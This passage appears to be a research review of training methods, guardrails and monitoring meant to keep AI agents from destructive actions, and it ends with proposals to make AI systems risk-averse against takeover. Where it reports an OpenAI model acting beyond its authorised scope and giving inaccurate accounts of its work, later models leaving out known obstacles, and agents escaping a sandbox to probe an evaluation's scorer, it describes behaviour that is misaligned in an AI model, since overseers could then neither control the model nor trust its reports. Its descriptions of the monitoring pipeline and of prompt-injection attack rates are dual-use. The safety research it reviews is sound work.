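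Agarwal and colleagues used reinforcement learning on whole runs instead. In their method, MOSAIC, the agent writes a plan, may add a safety check, and then calls a tool, answers, or calls a refusal tool that ends the run with a justification. Because refusal is an action, training can make it more or less likely in each situation. The agent also learns when to write the safety check. The training loss excludes the text that tools return, so the agent doesn't learn to imitate it.

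For each task the agent makes four runs, and a language model judge compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A win earns 1 point and a tie 0.5, so each run gets between 0 and 3 points. Smaller terms reward correct formatting and penalise long outputs. Agarwal and colleagues argue that direct comparison preserves the difference between an agent that refuses a malicious instruction at once and one that follows it for several steps before stopping, which single scores blur.

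Three models were trained on Agent-SafetyBench, which has 349 simulated environments and about 2,000 tasks, and tested on other benchmarks. The table shows each result before and after training. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far an agent gets with malicious tasks. The injection columns show the share of attacks that succeeded when delivered through the user's prompt (direct) or through tool results (indirect).

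| Model | Harm score | Malicious tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% | 40% → 33% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% | 46% → 43% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% | 28% → 39% |

Qwen2.5 became clearly safer. On a separate privacy test, it leaked information in 26% of cases, down from 32%, and became slightly more helpful. Phi-4 became less safe on every safety measure. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a correction to an overcautious model, and Phi-4 did improve by refusing far fewer benign tasks. But MOSAIC's objective doesn't limit how much safety a model can lose in exchange. If it had capped the rate of successful direct injections at Phi-4's starting rate of 19%, a Lagrange multiplier would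 have begun to rise as soon as the rate exceeded that cap.

A related weakness of the pairwise score is that it only ranks the four runs against each other. If all four destroy data, the least bad still gets 3 points, and training makes its actions more probable. The ranking still extracts a useful signal from a bad group, whereas a plain penalty of 1 for each violation would produce a four-way tie and give the agent nothing to learn from. But the ranking can't express a rule that some harm should almost never happen. MOSAIC therefore trains on preferences about safety and has no explicit risk objective.

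When Agarwal and colleagues scored each Qwen2.5 run separately instead of comparing pairs, refusals of malicious tasks fell from 87% to 79% and the harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Without the explicit safety check, refusals fell to 59%. They conclude that agents need explicit safety checks. Qwen3 doesn't fit that conclusion well. After training, it wrote a check on only 0.1% of turns but still resisted direct injections much better than before.

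Part of the benefit may not require training. GPT-4o never refused malicious tasks when it had no safety check and no refusal tool. When it was given both, with no change to its weights, it refused 92% of them and its harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07. It also began refusing 19% of benign tasks.

### Agents with an explicit constraint

*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a medical consultation as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It is built from 2,428 records of real visits to general practitioners, which two senior physicians checked. The agent can question and examine the patient, order tests, make a diagnosis, give treatment or refer the patient to a specialist. GPT-4o-mini plays the patient, and a consultation lasts at most ten turns. Rewards cover diagnosis, treatment and the choice between local treatment and referral. One constraint limits a safety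 cost, which the agent incurs when it fails to refer a patient who needs it or refers one who doesn't. Another limits spending on tests.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary GRPO and with Constrained GRPO, the Lagrangian version that Girgis and colleagues developed.

| Method | Correct diagnosis | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% | $445 |
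| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% | $438 |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% | $435 |

The constrained version is better in every column, and this is direct evidence from a multi-step agent with an explicit risk objective. But the safety gain is tiny. The two methods differ by only three of the 201 test patients who need a referral, which chance could easily explain. The agent still fails to refer more than four in five of these patients, which Chen and colleagues say is far from clinically acceptable.

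The safety multiplier was capped at 6 to keep training stable. Once a multiplier reaches its cap, further violations can't increase the weight on safety, and the method becomes the fixed penalty that constraints were supposed to replace.

The shared safety cost may also be a problem, because a policy can lower it by reducing either kind of error. A rule that treated every patient locally would miss every necessary referral, yet it would choose correctly between treatment and referral in 58.6% of the test cases, compared with 51.0% for the constrained agent. Separate thresholds for missed and unnecessary referrals would rule out such a rule. The two error rates can differ widely, as they did in models that Chen and colleagues tested without further training. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best diagnostic accuracy, 70.0%, but missed 67.2% of necessary referrals, while Kimi K2.6 missed only 40.3% but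 referred 71.8% of the patients who didn't need it.

*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) minimises spending on model calls subject to a constraint on reliability, whereas the usual approach maximises usefulness subject to a limit on spending. In each of up to four rounds, a cheap model such as LLaMA-2-7B attempts a question, and an expensive one such as GPT-4o evaluates the attempt and gives its own answer. A small policy network then accepts one of the two answers or starts another round. Training updates only this network, which has three layers of 64 units, and not the language models.

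The constraint comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of answers and adjusts the size of the set until it contains the right one with a chosen frequency. Here, the system follows every action to which the policy network gives a probability of at least $\kappa$ and collects the answers that result. With $C(Q)$ for that set on question $Q$, $Y^*$ for the right answer and $\mathcal{Y}(Q)$ for all the answers that the two models could have produced between them, the requirement is

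$$P\big(Y^* \in C(Q)\ \text{ or }\ Y^* \notin \mathcal{Y}(Q)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

with $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2. Training updates the network with a version of CPO and adjusts $\kappa$ after each question, and a final calibration on held-out questions sets its value for use. On two question-answering benchmarks, Si and colleagues report savings of up to 30% over other cost-aware methods at the required reliability.

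The guarantee is a formal constraint in an agent system, but it limits wrong answers rather than harm, and it counts questions that neither model can answer as successes. If 30% of questions are of that kind, a 90% requirement is met when the set of candidate answers contains the right one for only 60% of all questions. The method also depends on being able to follow several actions at once. A system can return two candidate answers to a quiz question, but an agent can't both delete a folder and keep it. For irreversible actions, somebody would have to turn the set into one decision, and the guarantee includes no rule for doing that.

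### More successful runs without better single actions

Reinforcement learning on whole runs raises task success. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, asked whether it does so by improving each decision. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and collected situations from the middle of runs, half from the original model's runs and half from the trained model's. They had each model propose 16 actions in every situation, then compared the average quality of the two models' actions.

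This needs a reliable score for single actions, which few tasks provide. The experiments used a game of crossing a frozen lake, where a program can calculate the exact value of every move, and a programming task, where unit tests can grade the code at each step. The trained model's actions were better in only 42.8% of situations in the game and 46.8% in the programming task. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the average score for single steps fell by 0.097.

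The trained model's advantage came from recovering better after mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action and let both models continue, the trained one chose better next actions in about two thirds of situations. It went on to solve 51.3% of the games, compared with 38.6% for the original model, and 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9%. Its advantage also shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when a tight turn limit left little room for repairs.

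An outcome reward gives the same credit to an agent that makes a mistake and repairs it as to one that never makes it. An agent can therefore become more successful while its first attempts get slightly worse. This is the wrong kind of improvement for irreversible actions, such as deleting a production database, because the agent can't repair the mistake. Zhu and colleagues warn about financial and database operations for this reason, but none of their tasks involved harm, so the warning is an inference from ordinary mistakes. It does suggest that penalizing the mistake itself would help, even when the agent later repairs it, because the two kinds of run would then receive different rewards.

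Scoring individual moves helped in the frozen-lake game, especially when turns were limited. On a tool-calling benchmark where steps can't be scored exactly, methods that give denser feedback did about as well as GRPO. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose varying the turn limit during training, which improved success across limits and reduced the decline in single actions. Their method pushes the agent to get things right sooner, but it does not distinguish between a slow repair and a destroyed archive.

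### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI has published more detail about training against destructive actions as its agents have gained autonomy. In November 2025, the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* listed "specialized safety training for harmful tasks and prompt injections" alongside sandboxing and configurable network access. OpenAI later trained GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 directly against destructive actions and overwriting user data.

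OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports changes to the model's training, from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on training in alignment values and another on obeying restrictions, with separate tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it respects automatic reviews of its actions.

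The safety overview doesn't mention a cost threshold, a Lagrange multiplier or a measure of the worst outcomes. OpenAI describes better data and grading, with monitoring as an additional layer. A company could use a constraint without announcing it, so the omission is only weak evidence about what happens in training. The closest thing to an adjustable risk level in the overview is that the model is trained to be more conservative with users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. This resembles the risk-conditioned model of Liu and colleagues, but it affects which requests the model refuses rather than how carefully it carries out actions such as deleting files.

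OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes a principle about controlling and communicating side effects. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi notes with some regret that a revision moved this principle from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, where they can. The change may make little practical difference, but a penalty for side effects would now have to depend on what each user has permitted.

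On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved the newer GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. According to Digital Trends, it would continue with a task without asking permission and sometimes used external tools or services when that could be unsafe. It had improved at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the task is complete. Jain said that it remains hard to balance persistence with staying in scope.

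This is the trade-off that a constraint is meant to control. If training only applies a fixed penalty for exceeding the user's authorisation, the reward for persistence can outweigh that penalty. None of the published accounts explains how OpenAI weighed the two, so this may not be what went wrong. The bar that Jain describes works like a threshold, but OpenAI applied it to the finished model, when the only choice left was whether to release the model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company will keep the same base model, look for the cause, and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. This plan changes the reward, but the description doesn't mention a limit.

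OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those for agents, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. thezvi considers the similar scores a step backward, arguing that such tests become more misleading as models improve. In training, a judge that relied on an agent's own summary would give a low cost to a run whose problems the agent had left out, so cost labels for such models have to come from the record of tool calls and their effects.

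## Can checks outside the model do the same job?

A check between an agent and its tools can block a deletion regardless of how the agent was trained, while a risk objective only makes the deletion less likely. This is a strong argument for using external checks instead of changing the model when a developer can describe the danger in advance.

### What a check can do that training cannot

Suppose the company with the full server adds a permission rule that lets the agent delete files only in one temporary directory. The rule works whether the agent misreads the task or obeys hostile instructions on a web page, because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. Anyone can read the rule, and an administrator can change it in minutes, whereas a developer who retrains the model has to repeat the tens of thousands of runs needed to confirm a low failure rate. Outside checks can also inspect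 parts of the agent that training doesn't change, such as its tools and its memory, where an attacker may have planted instructions for a later task.

But a fixed rule can't detect when a folder in the temporary directory holds the only copy of something. A check that uses a language model to judge each action might, though many such checks consider one step at a time and could miss the problem in the tweets.txt example. Many checks can only refuse an action, and every check adds delay.

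An outside check also leaves the agent's tendencies unchanged. If the agent attempts a ruinous deletion in 1% of runs and the check misses one attempt in 20, the company loses data once in 2,000 runs. Training that cut attempts to 0.1% of runs would reduce this to once in 20,000, if the check still missed one attempt in 20.

### A tail-risk budget with no training

Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety (TAS), the method of Pan and colleagues, addresses the single-step problem by enforcing a formal risk limit over the whole run. It leaves the model's weights alone. When the agent proposes an action, TAS samples 200 possible outcomes and gives each a cost. It then takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%, which is a spectral risk measure, and compares the result with what remains of a budget of 20:

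$$\sum_{k=190}^{200} w_k\,c_{(k)} \le 20 - C_t$$

Here $c_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest of the 200 costs, the weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and $C_t$ is the cost of the run so far. If the action would keep the run under budget, the agent takes it. If it would use up the budget exactly, the agent takes it and then stops. If it would exceed the budget, TAS returns to the state before the action, rules that action out and has the agent choose another. After about three failed attempts, it gives a standard safe response and ends the run. The rollback restores the agent's record of the run but can't bring back a deleted file, so the check has to catch such an action before it happens.

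Pan and colleagues tested TAS on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on tool-using agents, with four models ranging from Llama 3 70B to GPT-5.2. The table shows the average share of direct and indirect prompt injections that succeeded.

| Version | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9% | 48.6% |
| TAS | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| TAS with an average in place of the tail measure | 78.9% | 46.8% |
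| TAS with equal weights within the tail | 62.5% | 38.7% |
| TAS with one sampled outcome per action | 75.5% | 45.3% |

TAS cut successful attacks by about two fifths, though nearly half of the direct attacks still succeeded. It did not make the agents less useful. When not under attack, they completed 63.6% of tasks with TAS and 61.8% without it.

When an average replaced the tail measure, the defence had almost no effect. This isn't clear evidence that tail measures are better, because the swap also loosened the limit. An average can't exceed the average of the worst 5%, so the same budget lets more actions through. An average with a smaller budget might have done better.

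The result for equal weights is harder to explain. TAS's weights grow so slowly that the worst outcome in the tail counts only about 5% more than the mildest one, so the measure is nearly the same as CVaR. Making the weights equal still raised the success rate of direct attacks from 45.2% to 62.5%, far more than such a small difference should. Either that version changed something else as well, or the results are noisier than they look.

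TAS also depends on its own scorer to define cost. The scorer starts from keywords in the tool's name and arguments, then multiplies a base cost by factors for things like irreversible actions and personal data. A tool called delete_file gets a cost of 13.2 per use, while one called copy_file, which matches none of the published keywords, gets 2.6. Backing up a folder before deleting it therefore uses more of the budget than deleting it immediately. A tool called send_email matches two danger words and gets at least 21.6, which exceeds the whole budget whoever the recipient is. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then supplies a second score, which may correct such cases. Its prompt has an optional field for the attack's goal. A defender in real use would not know that goal, so any test that filled in the field would overstate how well the method works.

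The sampling has a similar weakness. In the paper's formulation, the model that runs the agent also generates the 200 outcomes. If it doesn't account for the possibility that a folder holds the only copy, none of the samples will include the loss. Even if it correctly estimates the risk at 1%, there is a 13% chance that no sample includes the loss.

TAS raises computation to 2.34 times the undefended level, but it is unclear how often it disrupts ordinary use by blocking harmless actions. Pan and colleagues report that TAS wrongly flags 36.7% of harmless cases when GPT-4o runs the agent on AgentDojo, another set of injection attacks. This figure seems to count all failed tasks, whatever the cause. Every rate in the comparison equals 100% minus the method's score for completing tasks, and the agent with no defence has a rate of 43.3% even though it has nothing to flag cases with.

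### Checking with the same model

An outside check doesn't require more knowledge than the agent has. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on three versions of the same 328 risky situations. In the first, the model read a short description, such as an agent deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they were important, and judged whether the action was risky. In the second, it judged the full record of the run. In the third, it took over as the agent just before the risky action.

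Every model recognised the risk in at least 98% of the short descriptions. The models recognised it in 60% to 88% of the full records, but as agents they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases. The gap between recognising risk and acting safely was no smaller in more capable models.

Tang and colleagues then used the same model in two extra roles. One copy rewrote the run as a short description, and another used this to criticise the proposed action before the agent carried it out. Across eight models, the average rate of safe behaviour rose from 14% to 69%. Safety instructions in the agent's prompt raised it only to 45%. The paper describes the result as a 55.3% reduction in risky actions, but the rate of safe behaviour actually rose by 55.3 percentage points. Helpfulness scores were similar with both methods, and one round of criticism gave most of the benefit.

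Because the checker had the same weights as the agent, the improvement came from asking a different question about a simpler description. The knowledge was already in the model, which suggests that training could teach the agent to use it. Tang and colleagues suspect that the gap arises partly because developers align models mostly in conversations. MOSAIC tries to close the gap by training an agent to write its own safety check.

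The study probably overstates how well the models recognise danger. Every situation in the recognition tests was risky, so the tests didn't measure false alarms on safe actions, and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Tang and colleagues also selected the situations the agents faced because earlier agents had behaved dangerously in them, and the models date from 2023 to early 2025. The low rates of safe behaviour therefore aren't estimates of how current agents behave in ordinary use.

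### Guardrails that look ahead

Refusing an action is safe only if stopping is safe. An agent that has deleted a folder's old location and not yet finished writing the new one may do more harm by stopping than by continuing. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, borrow a solution from control engineering called a safety filter, which replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. Their guardrail, ReGuard, predicts how close the agent will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it from now on:

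$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

The margin $\ell(s_t)$ is the distance from failure at step $t$, such as the gap between a car and the nearest obstacle, and it is negative once failure has occurred. If $z$ is the agent's information, a negative $V(z)$ means the agent can no longer avoid failure. A CMDP adds up costs over a run, but $V(z)$ uses the worst moment, so a long safe stretch can't compensate for a crash.

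Pandya and colleagues use reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a small, one-billion-parameter model to estimate this value for each proposed action and choose an alternative when the value is too low. ReGuard is therefore an outside check with its own risk objective. It leaves the agent's weights unchanged, and they used the same guardrail with three different agents. But they still needed a fixed definition of failure and a simulator that produces the relevant failures, now to train the guardrail instead of the agent.

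In a driving simulation described in text, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it chose every action. GPT-5, on its minimal reasoning setting and without special training, did so in 39.5%, and a version of the filter with access to the obstacles' true positions did so in 85.2%. When ReGuard was used as a filter for other models, the car reached the goal safely more often than with a guardrail that could only stop it. The stopping guardrail had the lowest crash rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, whereas a real car at speed would still have needed to brake or steer.

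ReGuard was also overconfident, recognising only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy would fail. The shopping test, in which the agent had to keep a cart under $50, had just eight starting carts. ReGuard succeeded on seven, as did GPT-4o without extra training, and the untrained small model on five. These results support training a guardrail to recover when a good simulator exists, but they are weak evidence for agents that manage files or databases.

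An approach that needs fewer resources is to prompt a general language model to predict an action's consequences. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026). They compared agents with no predictor, agents that could use one, and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on its predictions. The table shows results for the agents with no predictor and those with the mandatory check. Office scores run from 0 to 100, and household figures are the share of simulated robot tasks confirmed as both successful and safe.

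| Agent's model | Safety in office work | Completion of office work | Safe success in household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The mandatory check made all four agents safer in office work, a better result than the paper's title suggests, but it helped only one of the four in household tasks. It also multiplied token use by about 6.3 in office work and 3.2 in household tasks. Letting agents choose whether to consult the predictor was less useful. In office work, this made two agents safer and two less safe, and in household tasks GPT-5.6 Terra never consulted it.

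Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the predictions for the Qwen agent in office work. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so part of a guardrail's apparent benefit may come from obstructing the agent rather than predicting risks. When they replaced the predictions with the results of trying each action in a separate sandbox, the safety score was 84.7, slightly below the 85.1 from ordinary predictions. Each result described one action correctly, but the agent could still go wrong later.

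Several models missed many more risks when they had to look beyond the next action, which is where an agent most needs predictions. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable, but accuracy is a poor measure here because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are dangerous, a predictor that always answers "safe" is right 95% of the time but misses every dangerous action. A wrong prediction can also make the agent less careful. In one run, the agent received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead without checking further.

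### When the sandbox failed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the attack happened while the system was trying to complete a task. METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, reported in August that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

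If METR is right, pursuing the task gave the agents a reason to test their boundaries. The sandbox limited what they could reach but did not remove that reason. Penalising agents during training for leaving the authorised environment might have reduced the attempts, but it would not have closed the security gap, which another agent could have found.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) drew the lesson that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors them. It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave. Once a model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the system.

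OpenAI's monitoring has several stages, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Small classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Activity they flag gets further review, as does a random 5% of the activity they clear. A language model then reads the agent's reasoning and tool use, and if it finds something suspicious, another agent reconstructs what happened. Frontier reinforcement learning runs skip the classifiers and start with the language model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring requires extra computation equal to about 20% of the computation being monitored.

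When OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new system in place, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is a weak test, because OpenAI built up the system after learning from that incident. The network escape in September is better evidence. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also describes a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

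That is quick enough for an attack that unfolds over hours, but it would not have saved the 48,218 files that a coding agent's script reportedly destroyed in 103 seconds. Preventing fast, irreversible harm requires either a check before the action or an agent that doesn't attempt it.

Monitoring can also reveal failures that training can then address. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. The company used those failures to build new evaluations and improve the model's alignment. It also added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

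OpenAI has since proposed bringing these layers together in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. Under OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September, a case for reinforcement learning would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that developers should remove flawed training tasks, penalise attempts to exploit the grader, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and automatically pause a run when a monitor raises a serious alert. Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors.

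None of these training measures caps expected harm or the average of the worst outcomes. The guidelines don't cover deployment, and OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". Anyone making a safety case would still have to explain why the layers are sufficient together, and a good score for any one layer can't establish that.

### Which failures each layer catches

Permission rules and sandboxes are best at preventing harm that someone can specify in advance. If the agent has no access to the backups, no prompt injection can make it delete them. These barriers fail when they have a flaw, or when the agent needs permission to take the harmful action. Checks on each action can take its context into account, and a shared budget or a monitor of the whole run can catch harm that builds up gradually. Trained caution covers situations that no rule-writer foresaw, and can lead the agent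 to choose a safer plan long before any single action looks dangerous. But it is only a tendency, and hostile text can override it.

Combining the layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, 1% of those actions get past both. If they always miss the same actions, the second check adds nothing.

Several of the methods above make shared failures likely. Tang and colleagues use one model as both agent and checker, and Zhao and colleagues by default use one model as both agent and predictor. A checker that reads the same web page as the agent may follow the same hidden instruction. If a backup fails without an error message, the agent and checker may both treat it as successful. Training an agent and its guardrail in the same simulator, with the same cost model, gives them the same gaps. Containment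 and monitoring can also fail together, since an agent that escapes its sandbox may be able to alter the logs. OpenAI recommends storing transcripts where nobody can overwrite them.

Tests with random errors miss this problem because an attacker would look for errors that occur every time. In one such test, Pan and colleagues corrupted 10% of their scorer's outputs at random, and the success rate of direct attacks rose only from 45.15% to 45.61%.

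Training can also change how well an outside check performs. Suppose an agent makes 100 dangerous attempts in 10,000 runs. The danger is obvious in 90 of them, and in the other 10 the agent tries to delete the only copy of something from a folder that looks temporary. A check that stops every obvious attempt and half of the others catches 95% and lets five through. If training removes all the obvious attempts, the agent makes a tenth as many dangerous attempts, but five disasters still happen and the check's catch rate falls to 50%. If training instead halves the less obvious attempts and leaves the obvious ones alone, the expected number of disasters falls to 2.5. A developer who already has a good check should therefore aim the risk objective at what the check misses, and should test the check on the attempts the trained agent still makes.

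## Does trained caution hold in situations unlike the training?

A constraint limits harm only on the tasks that the training runs covered. Suppose tests show that an agent destroys data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, the limit its developer set. Its owner then connects a cloud storage tool that the agent never used in training. If 2% of its tasks now involve that tool, and it destroys data in a tenth of those, the overall failure rate is at least 1 in 500, twenty times the limit. Smaller changes matter too. Girgis and colleagues trained a driving model that exceeded its collision limit on ordinary test scenes. Deliberate attacks are worse, because attackers look for situations that training missed.

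Behaviour can also change with the stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the share of a gamble's expected value that a model would give up for certainty. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, this share rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% at the highest stakes, while two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. The larger models' increasing caution is reassuring, but a developer who tested them only with small sums would have missed it.

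Developers can't test an agent's caution in the most severe real situations, for example by giving it control of a hospital's live records. A simulation avoids the harm, but a capable agent may notice that it is in one. Developers therefore have to train on mild cases, such as an agent wiping a test server, and rely on the caution to generalise to severe ones.

### Small payments for a dangerous system

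The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill have proposed a kind of caution for the most extreme case, in which an AI system could try to take control from humans. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they recommend training systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. Each extra dollar should add less than the previous one to the system's utility, the quantity whose average it tries to maximise. Their running example, for a wealth of $x$ dollars, is

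$$u(x) = 1 - e^{-x/100}$$

Suppose the system can choose between a certain $40 and a 50% chance of $100. The $40 has a utility of 0.330 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.316, so the system takes the $40, even though the gamble pays $50 on average. It still accepts better bets, such as a 75% chance of $600 (expected utility 0.748) over a certain $5 (0.049). Economists call this pattern constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) because the system's choices between gambles don't depend on how much it already owns.

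CVaR would give different answers because it averages only the worst outcomes. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the system would take the $5 over the 75% chance of $600, because the worst 5% of the gamble's outcomes all pay zero. Expected utility includes every outcome, and the system is cautious because it values a huge prize little more than a moderate one. A developer uses CVaR to score a policy's runs, whereas Thornley and MacAskill want the system itself to weigh gambles by $u$. Developers might instil that preference by ordinary imitation, with no cost or threshold in the training objective, so the proposal need not involve a risk objective.

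The utility function matters for takeover because it never exceeds 1. Suppose a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, gives itself a 50% chance of seizing everything. If it is neutral towards risk, only an offer of more than half the universe would dissuade it. For a system with the utility function above, rebellion is worth at most 0.5. If it believes there is a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it $x$ dollars, it prefers to cooperate when

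$$0.51\left(1 - e^{-x/100}\right) > 0.5$$

This holds once $x$ reaches about $394. If the system assigned payment a 90% probability, about $81 would be enough. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 today equals roughly 10 cents a day indefinitely. Some payment is enough if and only if the system assigns a higher probability to being paid than to a successful rebellion.

More risk aversion isn't always safer. A system ten times as risk-averse as the one in the example would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, because $10 already gives it 63% of its maximum utility. A system 10,000 times less risk-averse than the example would still cooperate for about $3.94 million. Thornley and MacAskill therefore think training could miss the intended level of risk aversion by a wide margin and still be useful.

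Under the proposal, an aligned system should remain useful because it is cautious with its own resources, not its user's. Hedge fund traders are usually careful with their own money, but their bonuses reward them for taking risks with the fund's, and a company could pay an AI system in the same way. Because the caution applies to the system's own resources, the proposal offers little direct protection against ordinary accidents. A system that is careful with its own $40 has no particular reason to back up a customer's folder unless its pay depends on doing so.

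Suggested training methods range from written descriptions of the desired character to choices between real gambles for small sums. The most ambitious, payment-augmented reinforcement learning, keeps the usual reward but also pays the system for its score on each run. The payments make the score proportional to utility, apart from a possible constant. One such rule pays $-100\ln(1 - 0.98g)$ dollars for a score $g$ between 0 and 1, so a perfect score earns $391.

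Suppose the system can choose between a certain score of 0.55, which pays $77, and an even chance of scoring 0 or 1, which pays $196 on average. A system that maximized its average payout would gamble, but its score would average only 0.5, so training would push it away from gambling. A system with the utility function above would take the certain score.

### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether this preference carries over from small sums to enormous ones. Their group includes Thornley and is separate from the one that developed Ra-DPO. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on hypothetical choices with prizes of up to $100. They then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger and asked it to treat them as correspondingly large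 quantities of resources. In each test, a "cooperate" option offered a fairly high chance of a moderate payoff, and a "rebel" option offered a lower chance of a much larger one.

The researchers compared four ways of changing the model's choices. Supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 worked answers that followed the utility function. Tie training replaced 300 of these with questions in which two or three options were equally good. DPO used 600 pairs of answers, with the risk-averse choice labeled as better than the one with the highest average payoff. Activation steering left the weights unchanged and added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it answered.

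The table shows how often the model cooperated at astronomical stakes. The last column gives the slightly different figures from the workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*.

| Method | July 2026 paper | Workshop abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2.45% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 70% | about 65% |
| Tie training | about 70% | about 67% |
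| DPO | 52% | about 46% |
| Activation steering | 39% | poor on Qwen |

Training on small sums therefore had a large effect on choices about enormous ones. The group found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from Google and Meta. But even with the best methods, the model chose something other than cooperation about 30% of the time. At that rate, a system that faced ten such choices and made each independently would cooperate in all ten only about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say that the preference does not yet generalise consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe.

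They also trained a reward model that scored risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of comparisons. As in Tang and colleagues' tests, recognising the right choice was much easier than making it.

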